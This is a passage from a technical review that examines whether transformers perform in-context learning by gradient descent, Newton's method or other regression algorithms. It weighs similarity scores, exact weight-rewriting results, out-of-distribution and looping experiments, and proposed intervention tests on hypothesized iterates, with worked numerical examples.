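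The result for attention maps is less clear. Deutch and colleagues say in summary that untrained models score at least as well as trained ones, but for attention maps the trained model scores higher on three of the five datasets and on average. The comparison also omits the sixth dataset, AGNews, on which the trained model had its highest scores (0.18 for outputs and 0.50 for attention maps). Training seems to make attention maps change in somewhat similar ways under the two procedures. It is unclear why, because both procedures also teach the model to expect the same kind of label.

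### Layer causality

Deutch and colleagues also identified a structural reason why in-context learning can't be ordinary fine-tuning of the model itself. When a prompt contains examples, the activations at layer 5 depend only on the layers below, a restriction they call layer causality. Fine-tuning computes the gradient for layer 5's weights by propagating the error at the final output back through every later layer, so the gradient contains information that a forward pass has not yet computed when it reaches layer 5.

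The regression constructions don't have this problem because their gradient descent adjusts only a small linear function of the inputs, and the residuals it needs are already in the residual stream. Dai and colleagues' hypothesis concerns the weights of the whole transformer. Both are called "gradient descent", so evidence for the small linear case can easily be mistaken for evidence about language models.

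To see whether layer causality mattered, Deutch and colleagues devised a variant of fine-tuning that respects it. They apply the model's final readout to each layer's output, compute the error of the resulting next-word prediction, and use that error to update this layer alone. No gradient passes from one layer to another. The variant raised three of the four similarity measures:

| Average over six datasets | Ordinary fine-tuning | Layer-by-layer variant |
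|---|---|---|
| Attention output, scaled first | 0.187 | 0.279 |
| Attention output, corrected | 0.102 | 0.167 |
| Attention map, original | 0.435 | 0.283 |
| Attention map, corrected | 0.267 | 0.336 |

Both corrected scores fell on AGNews, and all the scores remain low. Deutch and colleagues warn that the variant's gradients are also much larger, which might raise the scores for reasons unrelated to layer causality. The untrained networks in their comparison had gone through ordinary fine-tuning, not the layer-by-layer variant, which might raise an untrained network's scores by as much.

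### Differences between in-context learning and gradient descent

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) make a broader critique. They distinguish the claim that some transformer weights run gradient descent for a given task from the claim that ordinary pretraining on text produces weights that do so for any well-defined task. Constructions and regression experiments support only the first claim.

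#### Assumptions about the weights and the training

Some of their objections concern the weights in von Oswald and colleagues' construction. In a model with vectors as long as those of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, the construction would require more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in the matrices that compute the relevance scores to be zero. LLaMA's real matrices are much less sparse. The construction's weights also depend on the number of examples in the prompt, but a network's weights can't change with the prompt. The language model GPT-J's ability to learn the AGNews task from examples also stayed about the same over a stretch of training while its weights kept changing.

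These points rule out the exact construction, but a network that stored its vectors in rotated coordinates could make the same predictions without the zeros. Softmax attention also divides by roughly the number of examples, because its weights add up to one. The objection about the difference in training is harder to answer. The regression networks were trained on long sequences of input-label pairs from the same family of tasks they were later tested on, and internet text contains few such sequences.

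#### Sensitivity to order

Another argument is that language models often give different answers when the same examples come in a different order, whereas gradient descent on a batch averages the examples' gradients, so their order makes no difference. Deutch and colleagues reply that order does matter when gradient descent takes the examples one at a time, as in Dai and colleagues' fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues tested this with 10 orderings of eight AGNews examples and found that in-context learning in LLaMA-7B was still considerably more sensitive to order than stochastic gradient descent or Adam, a common variant. This is evidence against the particular optimizers they ran, though a larger step size can also make sequential training more sensitive to order.

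#### Predictions and accuracy

Shen and colleagues then compared LLaMA-7B's predictions after in-context learning and after fine-tuning. They gave the model one to eight examples from four datasets, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data for up to 200 passes. Since nobody knows where in the network an implicit model would be, they fine-tuned either the whole network or a single matrix in a middle or deep layer. For each test item, they compared the 10 most likely next tokens. Reordering the examples in the prompt changed this list much less than switching from in-context learning to any form of fine-tuning.

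Shen and colleagues also compared models fine-tuned with different learning rates and for different lengths of time, and most pairs had little overlap. Low overlap between in-context learning and a fine-tuned model therefore can't rule out that in-context learning is gradient descent, because two runs of gradient descent can overlap just as little.

The differences in accuracy are more informative. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave an accuracy of 0.42 on AGNews and 0.49 on SST2. It took 512 examples to reach 0.69 and 0.75, which is comparable to in-context learning with only a few. Dai and colleagues' accuracies showed a similar gap. Shen and colleagues suggest that the examples in a prompt mainly help the model recognize a task it already knows. A model that has read thousands of film reviews already knows what a favorable review looks like and only needs to find out that it should answer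 "positive" or "negative". *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) also starts from this gap. It describes an attempt to train models so that gradient descent on a text has the same effect as putting the text in the prompt, which would be unnecessary if the two were already equivalent.

### Exact rewritings of the prompt as weights

More recent work avoids approximate similarity scores altogether. *Learning without training* proves that the effect of a prompt on a transformer block is exactly equal to a change in the block's weights. Let a be the attention output for a token without the context and a_C the output with it. The feed-forward network begins by multiplying this vector by a matrix W. Changing W by

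ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

gives (W + ΔW)a = Wa_C, so the feed-forward network receives the same signal as if the context were present. (Blocks that add their input to their output need a second correction, for example to a bias.)

In a one-dimensional example, suppose W is 3 and the attention output is 2 without the context and 5 with it. The context raises the product from 6 to 15, and changing the weight to 7.5 would do the same without the context. For another token, the attention output might be 1 without the context and 4 with it, so the weight would have to become 12. Each token needs its own update, so no single set of new weights replaces the prompt.

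The calculation is the same however the attention layer arrived at 5, whether by running gradient descent, copying a word or multiplying by random numbers. The paper points out that the result holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network, and for recurrent networks as well as attention layers.

The paper also describes the successive updates, one for each token added to the context, as gradient descent. A remark in the paper explains that this is always possible, because any change G to the weights is a gradient step on a loss defined from G itself. In the example, the change from 3 to 7.5 is a step of size 1 on the loss −4.5W. We can't learn anything about the task from such a loss, because we have to know the update before we can write the loss down.

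The paper does offer some evidence of a more substantive link. In a transformer trained on linear regression, the implicit updates pointed in nearly the same direction as those from fine-tuning the feed-forward weights, and both lowered test error in similar ways. This result could have turned out differently, so it is stronger evidence of learning than the theorem. But the network was trained on regression, not language, and an untrained network would be a useful control here too.

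#### Extensions to modern language models

*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the formula to every token position, every block and the usual placement of layer normalization, and checked it on a five-layer regression transformer. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) covered the designs of models such as Gemma, Llama and Falcon. In its tests, a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with updated weights and no prompt produced the same tokens as the original model with the prompt, as long as the tests used 32-bit numbers and recomputed the weights for each token.

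Goldwaser and colleagues' procedure first runs the original model on the full prompt and records the output of every layer. It then solves for weights that reproduce those outputs. The match therefore checks the algebra and the numerical precision, and is not a prediction about what the model will do. Infinitely many weight updates would work, and in theory an update to the last layer alone could reproduce the entire effect of the prompt. Goldwaser and colleagues state that the equivalence does not imply that the transformer runs this learning algorithm.

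#### A single update for all queries

A fixed update that has to work for every query is a real test, because it can fail. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, looked for one by fitting a single change in weights to the updates for many tokens. They then removed the instruction from the prompt and tested the altered Gemma 3 model:

| Task | Accuracy with the instruction | Accuracy with the fixed update |
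|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers | 100% | 100% |
| French to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Country to capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| New dictionary with 32 entries | 100% | 91% |

Some prompts evidently have an effect close to a fixed change in weights, while the effect of others depends much more on the query. Accuracy on the new dictionaries also dropped sharply when the questions were formatted differently from those used to fit the update. But Mazzawi and colleagues obtained the fixed update by imitating the prompted model's activations, not by taking gradient steps on examples. Their success shows that weights can store much of a prompt's effect, whatever process produced that effect.

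### What remains defensible

In-context learning in language models is not equivalent to fine-tuning the model's own weights, because even the outputs differ. Accuracy on SST2 differs by almost 19 percentage points between the two. Layer causality also prevents in-context learning from following the exact gradient at any layer but the last. The similarity scores for attention outputs aren't evidence of a looser resemblance either, since untrained networks score equally well.

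A more modest hypothesis, still open, is that some layers of a language model fit a small function to the examples in a prompt by gradient descent or a faster method, as the regression networks may do. The similarity scores provide little evidence about this, because they are calculated on the assumption that each layer applies gradient descent to its own weights. A test would have to specify the function, the error being minimized and the layers involved, and then show that the match disappears in an untrained network. It would also need tasks that the model can't recognize, such as an invented rule linking numbers to labels, so that the answer has to come from the examples.

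## Behaviour outside the training distribution and beyond the trained depth

An algorithm specifies a result for every valid input. Gradient descent (GD) accepts any list of regression examples, however large their values or unusual their directions. A network that runs GD should therefore follow GD's update rule even on prompts unlike its training data, and should fail where GD fails. A network that has only learned to answer familiar prompts well need not do either.

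*Beyond What Seems Necessary* includes this requirement in its definition of a network that implements gradient descent (GD). Every pass through the network must equal a GD update with the same step size, on every dataset. In the paper's single linear attention layer, only weights of one simple form, with the step size left free, meet the definition. Nobody can work out which weights meet it in a large softmax network, so researchers run out-of-distribution tests instead, giving the network unfamiliar prompts.

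### What each change should do

The candidate algorithms respond differently to changes in a prompt. In this table, GD starts from zero and uses a fixed step size, while iterative Newton computes its starting matrix from the prompt.

| Change | OLS | GD | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply all labels by c | prediction times c | prediction times c | prediction times c |
| Rotate all inputs, including the query | no change | no change | no change |
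| Multiply all inputs by c, with the same hidden weights | still exact | slow if c is small, divergent if c is large | same relative error |
| Spread the eigenvalues more widely | still exact | much more error left | somewhat more error left |
| Run more iterations | does not apply | slowly approaches OLS | quickly approaches OLS |

All three algorithms obey the rules for labels and rotations, so a network that breaks either rule can't be running any of them exactly. Because obeying both rules is consistent with all three algorithms, only the other changes can distinguish between them.

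GD overshot in the two-example problem when we enlarged one example. If we multiply both inputs and the query by 3 and compute new labels with the same weights, the right answer is 6, but eight GD steps of size 0.5 give about −67,550. If we divide them by 3 instead, GD moves too slowly and predicts 0.151 when the right answer is 0.667.

### A transformer that degrades gradually

Garg and colleagues ran a broad set of these tests on their 12-layer transformer. They had trained it on noise-free prompts whose inputs varied equally in all 20 directions. For the scaling tests, they multiplied either the hidden weight vector (and therefore the labels) or the inputs by a constant. These are the errors with 40 examples, where OLS makes none:

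| Factor | Error with scaled weights | Error with scaled inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.58 |

The network handles scaled labels fairly well, but its predictions do not grow exactly in proportion to the labels. Tripling the labels raised the squared error 46-fold, but it would have risen ninefold at most if the predictions had scaled proportionally.

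Scaling the inputs degraded performance much more, but the network did not fail the way GD would have. At a factor of 3, it still did better than always answering 0, whereas GD with a typical step size would have diverged. GD would be stable on these inputs only with a step size below about 0.08 (for gradients averaged over the examples), and it would then need hundreds of steps to match the network's accuracy on ordinary prompts. This agrees with Fu and colleagues' conclusion that a 12-layer network does not run plain GD with a few steps per layer, and the evidence does not depend on fitted readouts.

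#### Changed eigenvalues

Garg and colleagues also drew inputs whose variance along the i-th direction was proportional to 1/i², so the largest variance was 400 times the smallest. The network matched OLS with up to 10 examples, but its error levelled off with more. An iterative algorithm that took too few steps would show the same pattern, because the remaining error lies in the low-variance directions, which such algorithms fit last. Limited numerical precision would have a similar effect.

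This test also counts against GD with a large fixed step size. Because Garg and colleagues kept the average squared length of the inputs the same, the variance in the direction of largest variance was about 12.5, compared with 1 in training. The best single GD step for ordinary prompts with 40 examples has a size of about 0.66. On these inputs, a step of that size would make the error in that direction seven times as large.

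Another of their tests changes the eigenvalues less obviously. To rule out a nearest-neighbour method, they gave each coordinate the same sign in all the example inputs but let the query have any signs, so that such a method would have no similar examples to copy from. The network passed, with an error of 0.004 for 40 examples. But inputs that share their signs also have a large average component, which makes their variance (measured from zero) about 13 in one direction and 0.36 in each of the other 19. The rise in error from 0.0006 to 0.004 may therefore come from the changed eigenvalues rather than the mismatch between examples and query.

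#### Noisy labels

Garg and colleagues trained the transformer only on noiseless labels. When they then added noise, it reproduced a known failure of OLS, in which the error peaks near 20 examples and then falls. The peak occurs because S usually has an eigenvalue close to zero when there are about as many examples as unknowns. OLS divides by this eigenvalue, which greatly magnifies the noise. A better method for noisy data would shrink its estimate and avoid the peak.

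The agreement supports the whole family of regression algorithms, since Newton's method and a long run of GD also have this peak. The peak's height could distinguish these algorithms, because OLS multiplies the part of Xᵀy along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1/λ, while k steps of GD multiply it by at most kη. Garg and colleagues report that the network follows OLS closely except near 20 examples, where the height would be informative.

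### A layer that fails the way its algorithm does

A network can fail an out-of-distribution test because it runs the algorithm being tested for. For example, *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* proves that a trained linear attention layer tolerates several kinds of shift but not a shift in the input distribution.

The reason is the fixed preconditioner in the single GD step that such a layer performs. Suppose the training inputs have variance 1 in every direction and prompts are long. The layer then predicts approximately

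q · (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

If we multiply all the inputs and the query by c, each label grows by a factor of c, each product yᵢxᵢ by c², and the layer's prediction by c³. The correct answer grows only by c, so the prediction is c² times too large. With c = 3, the prediction is nine times the correct answer, while OLS remains exact. If we scale only the labels, the layer's prediction stays correct.

The hypothesis predicts this failure in detail. The factor of nine shows that the layer still applies the same GD step, although the collapse in its accuracy on rescaled inputs, taken alone, might suggest that it had learned no general procedure.

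The paper also reports that the linear layer still fails after training on prompts with varying input distributions, because one fixed matrix can't be the inverse of several different covariances. Larger softmax transformers were more robust, especially when their training prompts varied in this way. They must adapt to the prompt somehow, but they could do so through Newton's method, GD++ or many other procedures.

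### Errors that stop shrinking

Iterative algorithms can reach almost any accuracy if they run for long enough. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) tested whether transformers can do the same. They trained networks with up to 64 layers and used 20 noise-free examples with inputs of five numbers, which is enough to determine the answer completely.

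At first, the transformers' accuracy improved with depth faster than gradient descent improves with steps, as Fu and colleagues had found, but going from 32 to 64 layers made very little difference. The deepest networks had a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁸, whereas gradient descent kept improving almost to the limit of 32-bit arithmetic, where squared errors are around 10⁻¹⁴. Liu and colleagues conclude that transformers are not learning standard numerical algorithms.

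However, Liu and colleagues' own experiments suggest another possible cause. Gradient descent and Newton's method both need accurate multiplication, which softmax attention does poorly. Two-layer transformers learned to copy values or combine them linearly with squared errors below 10⁻⁸, but an eight-layer transformer trained to multiply pairs of numbers only reached an error of about 10⁻⁶. They also prove that a single softmax attention layer can't compute squares exactly for all inputs.

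A gradient descent loop built from inaccurate multiplications would stall in the same way. Suppose each layer halves the remaining error but adds 0.00005 of its own. The error then settles near 0.0001, or 10⁻⁸ when squared, however many layers follow. An early rise in accuracy followed by a plateau therefore doesn't distinguish an imprecise iterative algorithm from some other mechanism.

The level of the plateau also depends on more than the architecture's limits. *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, an earlier paper by Liu, Grogan and colleagues, reported a plateau at 10⁻⁵. In the later work, they tried BaseConv, a network that multiplies its values directly and can represent gradient descent with a squared error of about 10⁻¹³. Trained from start to finish on regression, it did no better than a transformer. Random variation between batches of training data was a major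 obstacle to higher precision. The plateau is good evidence against an exact implementation, but it doesn't identify what the network does imprecisely.

#### Targets ten times as large

Another of their results is harder to explain by imprecision alone. They trained a 12-layer transformer on prompts with controlled eigenvalues, then scaled up the hidden weights and therefore the labels. They describe this as scaling the inputs, but the distribution of the example inputs and the eigenvalues of S stayed the same. Scaling the weights by 10 raised the squared error by a factor of 10⁸. An algorithm that follows the rule for labels, as OLS, GD and Newton's method all do, would have raised it by a factor of at most 100, so the network does not follow that rule.

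Even so, a network designed to compute OLS can break this rule badly. Hagiwara's construction uses layer normalization to perform division, which works only while the two small entries of a vector such as (2, 0.003, −0.003, −2) barely affect its standard deviation. Multiplying the labels by 10 makes the small entries 10 times as large. The relative error of the division then grows 100-fold, the absolute error 1,000-fold and the squared error a millionfold. With labels 1,000 times as large, the small entries become 3 and −3, and the result is 45 per cent too low.

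The construction works over a limited range, like a pocket calculator that multiplies correctly until the result has too many digits for the display. This limit doesn't mean that the calculator uses a different algorithm for small numbers. A transformer could have a limited range for similar reasons, since softmax, layer normalization and feed-forward layers can approximate multiplication well over the values seen in training and poorly elsewhere. Garg and colleagues' experiments with network size fit this explanation, since larger networks generally did better on shifted prompts, even when their error on ordinary prompts barely improved.

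The comparison is limited because an engineer can work out from the calculator's circuits exactly when it will overflow, while a researcher usually learns a transformer's range by seeing it fail. The researcher can then excuse any failure by saying that the prompt was out of range.

### Directions missing from training

Every direction in Garg and colleagues' tests had also occurred in training. In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) removed this overlap by training a transformer only on inputs from a random 10-dimensional subspace of the 20-dimensional input space. They tested the transformer on that subspace, on the 10-dimensional subspace perpendicular to it, and on the full space.

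Ordinary least squares, plain gradient descent and Newton's method treat all directions alike, so each would perform as well on the perpendicular subspace as on the training subspace. The transformer performed well only on the training subspace. When Hill and colleagues mixed components from the two subspaces in the inputs, the error rose gradually with the share from the perpendicular subspace.

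By contrast, Garg and colleagues' network, trained on all 20 directions, predicted accurately on prompts confined to a random 10-dimensional subspace, with an error of 0.0014 with 20 examples. Hill and colleagues suggest that the network succeeded because the shift was between the examples and the query, but only some of Garg and colleagues' tests had that kind of shift. A better explanation for the subspace result is that training had covered every direction.

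Hill and colleagues conclude that OLS, GD and similar rules can't explain how these networks generalize. This is true of the whole network on all possible inputs, but the network may still contain a regression algorithm that never receives the unfamiliar inputs in a usable form. A transformer first multiplies each input by a weight matrix learned from the training inputs. If those inputs all lie in one subspace, they provide almost no information about how the matrix should map perpendicular directions. Rotating the unfamiliar prompts into the familiar subspace would turn them into ordinary training prompts, which the same layers would solve.

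A GD variant can also fail this way. The training loss of a linear attention layer does not depend on what its preconditioner does in directions that never occur in the training data, so the preconditioner's entries for those directions could have any value.

Hill and colleagues tested whether the network ignored the unfamiliar part of each input by comparing it with OLS run on the familiar part alone. The errors differed, so the network did not simply ignore the unfamiliar part. It could still be running an algorithm that the unfamiliar part disturbs, because an untrained part of the first matrix would add noise.

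In a companion experiment they restricted the hidden weight vectors instead of the inputs and got very similar results. A well-trained network should fail here. If every training problem has its weights in a known 10-dimensional subspace, 10 examples are enough to find them, while OLS needs 20. The best solution for the training task therefore differs from OLS and relies on an assumption that the new problems violate.

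#### The gap on familiar prompts

Hill and colleagues also found that, even without a distribution shift, OLS had an error several orders of magnitude smaller than the transformer's when there were more examples than unknowns. This gap rules out an exact solver. They regard it as clear evidence that transformers do not emulate OLS, but any iterative method that stops after a fixed number of steps leaves a similar gap. Ridge regression, a version of OLS that shrinks the weights, also left one in their comparison.

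#### A signature of familiar prompts

To look for a cause of the failures, Hill and colleagues examined the residual stream just before the final readout. For each prompt, they took the vectors at all the input positions and calculated the main directions in which these vectors extend (the singular vectors). The same two directions, which they call a spectral signature, dominated on every familiar prompt, but the main directions varied from one unfamiliar prompt to the next.

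Hill and colleagues then defined a region that should contain 95 per cent of familiar prompts. For the network trained on the subspace, 94 per cent of held-out familiar prompts fell inside it, but only 19 per cent of prompts from the perpendicular subspace did. For a network trained on the full space, the figures were 91 and 93 per cent. The signature therefore depends on the training data, not on a special property of the perpendicular prompts.

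The final vectors would span exactly two stable directions if each were a constant vector plus the prediction times the readout direction. A network could produce this pattern whatever algorithm it used to compute the prediction. The signature also correlated with lower error, but the correlation pooled familiar and unfamiliar prompts, which differ in both signature and error.

The signature is more useful for checking whether the network is operating as usual on a new prompt. If the network fails and the signature is missing, its later layers are probably not operating as usual, so the failure is weak evidence about how it solves ordinary prompts. A wrong answer with the signature intact would be better evidence against the proposed algorithm.

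### Running a network for longer

Running extra iterations is a different test, because the computation can continue beyond its trained length even when the prompt resembles the training data. An ordinary transformer is poorly suited to this test because its layers may store the estimate in different formats, so repeating the last layer could fail even if the network runs an iterative algorithm. A looped transformer avoids this problem because it applies the same weights at every iteration.

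Even a loop that runs GD exactly can fail to converge. If the training loss measures the answer only after five passes, training may produce a step size that is slightly too large for some prompts. When a step multiplies the error in one direction by −1.1, the error is 1.6 times its original size after five passes and 117 times after 50. A researcher who knows the step size and the eigenvalues can predict which prompts will diverge and how fast, and divergence on those prompts would be evidence that the loop runs GD.

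#### Networks trained on single steps

Liu and colleagues came close to a direct test by training three-layer networks on single steps of gradient descent. They gave the networks a regression problem and a current estimate, and trained them to output the gradient. To reach high precision, they adjusted the learning rate according to how well the training signals from different batches agreed, and averaged successive weight updates. Both the BaseConv and linear attention networks reached a squared error near 10⁻¹³.

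They then placed each trained network in an ordinary GD loop, where it supplied the gradient at every step. The combined procedure reached an error of about 10⁻¹², 100,000 times lower than that of their best transformer trained end to end. With BaseConv in the loop, larger targets increased the error 10,000 times less than they did for the transformer. The linear attention network generalized almost as badly as the transformer, and its estimates eventually diverged.

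These two networks matched a GD step almost equally well on the training distribution, but only one behaved like GD when applied repeatedly. A match on one step is therefore not enough to predict the result of many steps. Repetition can produce estimates that were not in the training data, and small errors can grow from one pass to the next.

The experiment shows that a network can learn the gradient well enough to use in a loop, but Liu and colleagues wrote the loop themselves, including the subtraction and the step size. They also trained networks to produce the result of up to four gradient descent steps at once, with an error around 10⁻¹⁰. They could not train deeper networks stably without normalization layers that reduced precision.

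In *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, Huang, Wang and Lee (2025) supplied the intermediate steps in another way, by having a one-layer linear transformer write each estimate of the weight vector into its input sequence and read it back to compute the next. The best such network performs only one GD step without these written estimates but can perform several with them. They prove that an idealized form of training finds suitable weights and that the trained network also works on new input distributions. However, training included the true GD iterates, so the match with GD shows that the network learned what it was taught. According to Huang and colleagues' review of related work, Gatmiry and colleagues proved that a linear looped transformer with a particular update procedure can also learn multi-step GD.

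#### More passes during training

*Beyond What Seems Necessary* varied the number of passes during training, which is different from running a trained network for longer. A toy example shows why extra passes during training can help on unfamiliar problems even when they no longer help on familiar ones. A function on the numbers 0, 1 and 2 should send 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 0, but training covers only the first two. A learner that applies its function once can fit the training data and send 2 anywhere. A learner that must apply the same function four times before answering can fit the training data only if it also sends 2 to 0, because no function repeated four times can send 0 to 1 and 1 to 2 while sending 2 to 1 or leaving it at 2.

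The paper found a similar trend in looped transformers on a synthetic algorithmic task, where accuracy on familiar inputs levelled off after a few loops but accuracy on unfamiliar inputs kept improving. Reusing the same weights thus favours general procedures, but good generalization doesn't show which procedure the network learned.

#### Different starting points

A looped network is path independent if it reaches the same answer from different starting states. Gradient descent with a suitable step size has this property when the examples determine the weights. It doesn't when there are fewer examples than unknowns, because it never changes the part of the estimate that lies in directions the examples don't cover. A network that runs gradient descent should therefore be path independent on the first kind of prompt and depend on its starting state in a specific way on the second.

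Path independence alone is weak evidence of iteration. A loop that ignored its current state and recalculated the ordinary least squares solution on every pass would be perfectly path independent. The researcher also has to check that the estimate improves gradually, at the rate expected of the algorithm.

Long runs could also distinguish GD from Newton's method on prompts with fewer examples than unknowns, even though the two algorithms can pass through the same estimates on a regression problem. In a direction that the examples don't cover, S has an eigenvalue of zero, and the Newton update reduces to M ← 2M. The value there should be exactly zero, but in ordinary computer arithmetic a rounding error would double at every iteration until it spoiled the prediction. GD would leave that part of its estimate unchanged.

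### Predictions that can fail

A claim that a network implements an algorithm can be made to fit almost any result if it only names the algorithm. If the network performs well on scaled inputs, proponents of the claim can suppose that it adapts its step size, and if it performs poorly, they can suppose that the prompt was out of range. A fair test requires them to choose between such assumptions beforehand.

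Anyone who claims that the 12-layer regression transformer runs about three Newton iterations per layer first has to say how the network sets the starting matrix. If it scales that matrix to suit each prompt, multiplying the inputs by a constant should not change the relative error. If the scale is fixed in the weights, around 20 iterations should leave nearly every prompt either solved or wildly wrong, because each iteration squares the error. Garg and colleagues' network, which has the same design and was trained on the same task, fits neither prediction. Its error rose from 0.0006 to 0.043 when the inputs were doubled and to 0.58 when they were tripled.

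Supporters could reply that Newton's method describes the network only for a limited range of inputs. The range would have to be narrow, since doubling the inputs already raised the error about 70-fold. To make the reply testable, they would have to derive the limit from something other than the failed prompts, such as how accurately the network multiplies numbers of different sizes, and then show that the errors begin at that limit.

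The prediction should also include the expected wrong answers, as the factor of nine does for a single linear layer. To distinguish two algorithms, researchers need prompts on which the algorithms' predictions differ by more than the network's usual error. They should choose the step size, starting point and number of steps per layer using familiar prompts, and keep them unchanged for unfamiliar ones.

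## Intervening on the hypothesized iterates

A network may fail on an unfamiliar prompt only because the prompt is outside the range it was trained on. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a familiar prompt and changing one intermediate value during the run. This is the most direct test of the causal claim, because the algorithm's update rule determines what should follow from the change.

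Readouts can't replace this test, because a value that a probe can decode may have no influence on the output. Layers add to the residual stream and don't have to erase anything, so a vector can still contain labels and old intermediate results after the last layer that used them.

### The overwrite-and-continue test

The researcher picks a layer where the network presumably holds the iterate wₖ, replaces wₖ with a chosen vector w′, lets the remaining layers run as usual and records the prediction. The researcher then runs the candidate algorithm from w′ for the number of steps that the remaining layers are supposed to perform, and compares its prediction with the network's.

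To overwrite a value, the researcher needs to know how the network stores it. Suppose a linear readout Wᵀa recovers the estimate from the activations a. The smallest edit to a that shifts the readout by d is then W(WᵀW)⁻¹d. This edit changes the readout, but later layers respond only if they use the same part of the activations.

A researcher should estimate the step size and the number of steps per layer from unedited prompts, so that no free parameters remain when testing the edits. The researcher can then try many edits of different sizes and directions.

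### What each algorithm predicts

In GD, an error introduced into the estimate at one step affects all later ones. Suppose we add an error d to wₖ. Both the edited and the unedited run add the same term aXᵀy at each step of size a, so this term cancels when we subtract one run from the other. After n more steps, the difference between the runs is

(I − aS)ⁿd.

In the two-example problem, where a is 0.5 and S has eigenvalues 1 and 0.2, an eight-layer GD network should leave these shares of the error in its final estimate:

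| Edit made after layer | Steps left | Share left, eigenvalue 1 | Share left, eigenvalue 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.016 | 0.531 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.656 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Adding 1 to the first entry of w₄ should therefore raise the final answer only from 1.566 to 1.628, while adding 1 to the second entry should raise it to 2.222. Doubling the edit should double its effect.

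In iterative Newton, overwriting the weight estimate does not affect later iterates, but an error in Mₖ does. If Mₖ equals the true inverse plus an error E, the next matrix has the error −ESE, so the relative error is squared. In the slow direction of the example, the true inverse is 5. Setting Mₖ to 5.5 in that direction gives an error of 10 per cent, which falls to 0.01 per cent after two iterations. A GD estimate that is off by 10 per cent in the same direction is still off by 8.1 per cent after two steps.

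The next iteration squares the error introduced by an edit only if Mₖ was already close to the inverse. If the unedited matrix has error R = I − MₖS and the edit changes it to R + D, the error after the next iteration is R² + RD + DR + D². Early in the run, when R is still large, the effect of a small edit is therefore roughly proportional to its size, as in GD.

Large edits separate the two algorithms more clearly. GD with a stable step size recovers from any estimate. Newton's method recovers in the slow direction only if the new value lies between 0 and 10. If we write in 12.5, the remaining error is −1.5, which becomes 2.25 and then about 5.06.

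Conjugate gradient would give a third result. Its usual form computes each new gradient from the previous gradient and search direction, not from the current estimate, so an error in the estimate alone carries through to the output unchanged.

| Program | Error added to the estimate | Error added to the matrix or the transformed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| GD | multiplied by 1 − aλ at each step | no such variable |
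| Iterative Newton | no later effect | squared at each iteration, once Mₖ is near the inverse |
| GD++ | shrinks at a rate that varies between layers | alters all later steps |
| Conjugate gradient | persists at full size | no such variable |
| Closed-form solver | no later effect | no such variable |

The residual stream complicates these predictions because an edit stays there until some layer removes it. If the final readout uses the edited direction, the change can reach the output at full size even if no layer used it. An edit that persists unchanged is therefore no evidence of an iterative algorithm. Evidence for GD would be later layers removing the share of the error that GD predicts along each eigenvector.

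### When an edit has no effect

If editing the network's estimate barely changes its answer, that doesn't show whether the network uses the estimate, because gradient descent corrects its own errors. In the example, four steps remove 94 per cent of an error along the fast direction, so a network that uses its estimate at every step could still give nearly the same answer after the edit.

The researcher can reduce the ambiguity by editing a late layer or by choosing a direction with a small eigenvalue. Prompts with fewer examples than unknowns are especially useful because the examples leave some directions uncovered. GD never corrects the estimate in those directions, so the edit should reach the output in full there, but it should shrink in the directions that the examples cover.

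Reading the next layer also helps distinguish GD from a solver that calculates each iterate afresh. If we add 1 to both entries of w₄, one GD step should leave 0.5 of that error in the first direction and 0.9 in the second. The other solver would leave no error in either direction.

The problem is worse for fast algorithms. If each layer of Fu and colleagues' network performed three Newton iterations, one layer would raise the remaining error to the eighth power. An edit that left half the error in some direction would leave only 0.4 per cent of it one layer later. The effect of editing Mₖ might then be visible only in the layer immediately after the edit.

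### Estimates stored as residuals

If a network stores its estimate as residuals, as in the gradient descent construction of von Oswald and colleagues, there is no weight vector to overwrite. To add d to the implicit estimate, a researcher has to subtract d·xⱼ from each example's label slot and d·q from the query's slot.

Editing only some of the slots gives misleading results. Suppose we try to add 1 to the second weight after the fourth of eight layers:

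| Slots edited | Final prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 1.566 |
| Examples and query | 2.222 |
| Query only | 2.566 |
| Examples only | 1.222 |

All four predictions come from the same GD network. The edit to the query's slot persists at full size because the sums in later layers leave out the query. A researcher who tested only that slot might conclude that the network never uses its estimate. Editing only the examples moves the prediction in the wrong direction because the later layers correct for an increase in the second weight that the query's slot never received.

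Intervening on the Newton construction of Fu and colleagues requires similar care. Each position holds Mxₜ, so changing M by E means adding Exₜ at every position. An edit at a single position doesn't correspond to any change in M.

### Interventions on regression transformers

No well-known study of regression transformers appears to have run the full test, in which a researcher overwrites an iterate inside the network and compares what the network computes next with what the algorithm computes when restarted from the new value. Two experiments come close in different ways.

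*How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2023) used a harder task. A small neural network, the same for all prompts, computes features from the raw input, and the label is a linear function of those features. Probes on a 12-layer transformer suggested that its lower layers compute the features and its upper layers do the regression.

To test whether the upper layers of one trained transformer perform linear regression, Guo and colleagues removed its first four layers and gave the remaining layers ordinary linear regression problems. The upper layers need input in the format that the lower layers produce, so the researchers trained a small adapter to convert the new prompts. With a one-layer transformer as the adapter, the upper layers predicted almost as well as the best possible method. A one-layer transformer trained on its own did no better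 than chance, so the adapter could not have done most of the regression. Purely linear adapters gave reasonable but worse results.

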